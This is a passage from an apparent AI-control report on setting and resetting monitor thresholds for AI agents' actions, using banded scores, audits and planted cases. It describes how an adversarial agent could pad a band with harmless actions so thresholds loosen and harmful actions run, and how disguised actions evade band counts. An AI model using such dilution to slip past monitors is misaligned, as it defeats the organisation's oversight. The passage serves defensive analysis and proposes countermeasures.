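Compared with using all 500 reviews on band 3, this would increase losses by about 1,230 a day, or a quarter of what the reviews save. Most of the increase comes from the audits of accepted actions, which also take the longest to produce an estimate. The main reason to do them is still that they protect against an informed adversary. If an audit finds a harmful action, the organisation should investigate at once, without waiting for enough cases to calculate a rate.

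The other bands are much easier to measure. After 20 days, reviewers would have checked 100 actions in each of bands 4 and 5, enough to estimate the share of harmful actions to within about 9 percentage points. After ten days, they would have checked 3,650 actions in band 3 and found about 60 harmful ones, which puts the share between 1.2% and 2.1%. That whole range is above 0.99%, the share at which accepting and rejecting are equally good, so rejecting the unreviewed actions in band 3 is still right.

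Reviewers' mistakes could reverse this conclusion. If reviewers caught only 60% of the harmful actions in band 3, they would report a share of 0.98%, and the organisation would think it should accept the unreviewed actions. The organisation has to divide the reported share by the catch rate from the planted cases before comparing it with the threshold.

### When to reset the thresholds

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* lists three reasons why a fraud model goes out of date: fraudsters adapt, honest customers change their behaviour, and the model gets data from other models, which also change. All three have equivalents in AI control, and an organisation can watch for signs of them.

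The easiest sign to check is the number of actions in each band, because counting them requires no reviews. Band 3 normally has 915 actions a day and would vary by about 30 through chance, so a rise to 1,100 would need an explanation. If 40 harmful actions moved from band 5 to band 2, the size of band 2 would not noticeably change, as the previous section noted. But band 5 would shrink from 50 actions to 10, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If an agent disguised its actions from the start, band 5 would never have contained them, so its count would not fall.

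A change in how scores relate to verdicts is more direct evidence. If reviewers used to find that 25% of the actions in band 4 were harmful and now find 10%, a score in that band no longer indicates the same probability of harm. The organisation should then re-estimate *p* for each band and recalculate the thresholds. To avoid reacting to chance, it could change how it treats a band only when the whole confidence interval for that band's *p* lies on the other side of a threshold.

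A new monitor or a new agent immediately makes the old estimates unreliable, so the organisation shouldn't wait for signs of trouble before measuring again. It can temporarily run the old and new monitors side by side and have people review the actions on which the monitors disagree most. The census plan used its two matching methods in this way. In the 2011 data, only about 3,300 pairs were matched by one method and firmly rejected by the other, few enough for clerks to review every one.

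### Resetting on data that an adversary has shaped

Resetting the thresholds regularly lets an adversary move them. In the running example, rejecting unreviewed actions in band 3 is right only because 15 of its 915 actions are harmful. If agents proposed an extra 600 harmless actions a day that scored in band 3, the harmful share would fall to 0.99%. With more than 600, the cost rule would accept the whole band. Even with an accurate random sample and a correct calculation, the band's 15 harmful actions a day would then run, in addition to those in bands 1 and 2.

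Audits would reveal the mistake slowly. If the organisation spread 100 audits a day over the three accepted bands in proportion to possible damage, reviewers would take about 12 days on average to find the first harmful action in band 3. By then about 175 such actions would have run.

Thresholds should therefore probably be easier to tighten than to loosen. The organisation could tighten them as soon as the evidence supports it, but loosen them only after several months of data and with a named person's approval. However, unnecessary rejections of honest agents' actions would then continue for longer. An adversary could also provoke tightening to disrupt other work, though that would do less damage than getting harmful actions accepted.

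It would also help to limit how much any one source can contribute to the estimates. If the 600 extra actions all came from work that one person started, the organisation could calculate *p* separately for that source and leave everyone else's threshold unchanged. Before every change, it should also test the monitor on a fixed set of known harmful actions, and refuse to loosen a threshold if doing so would let more of them run. Because the set is fixed, an agent can't dilute it by adding harmless actions to the day's traffic.
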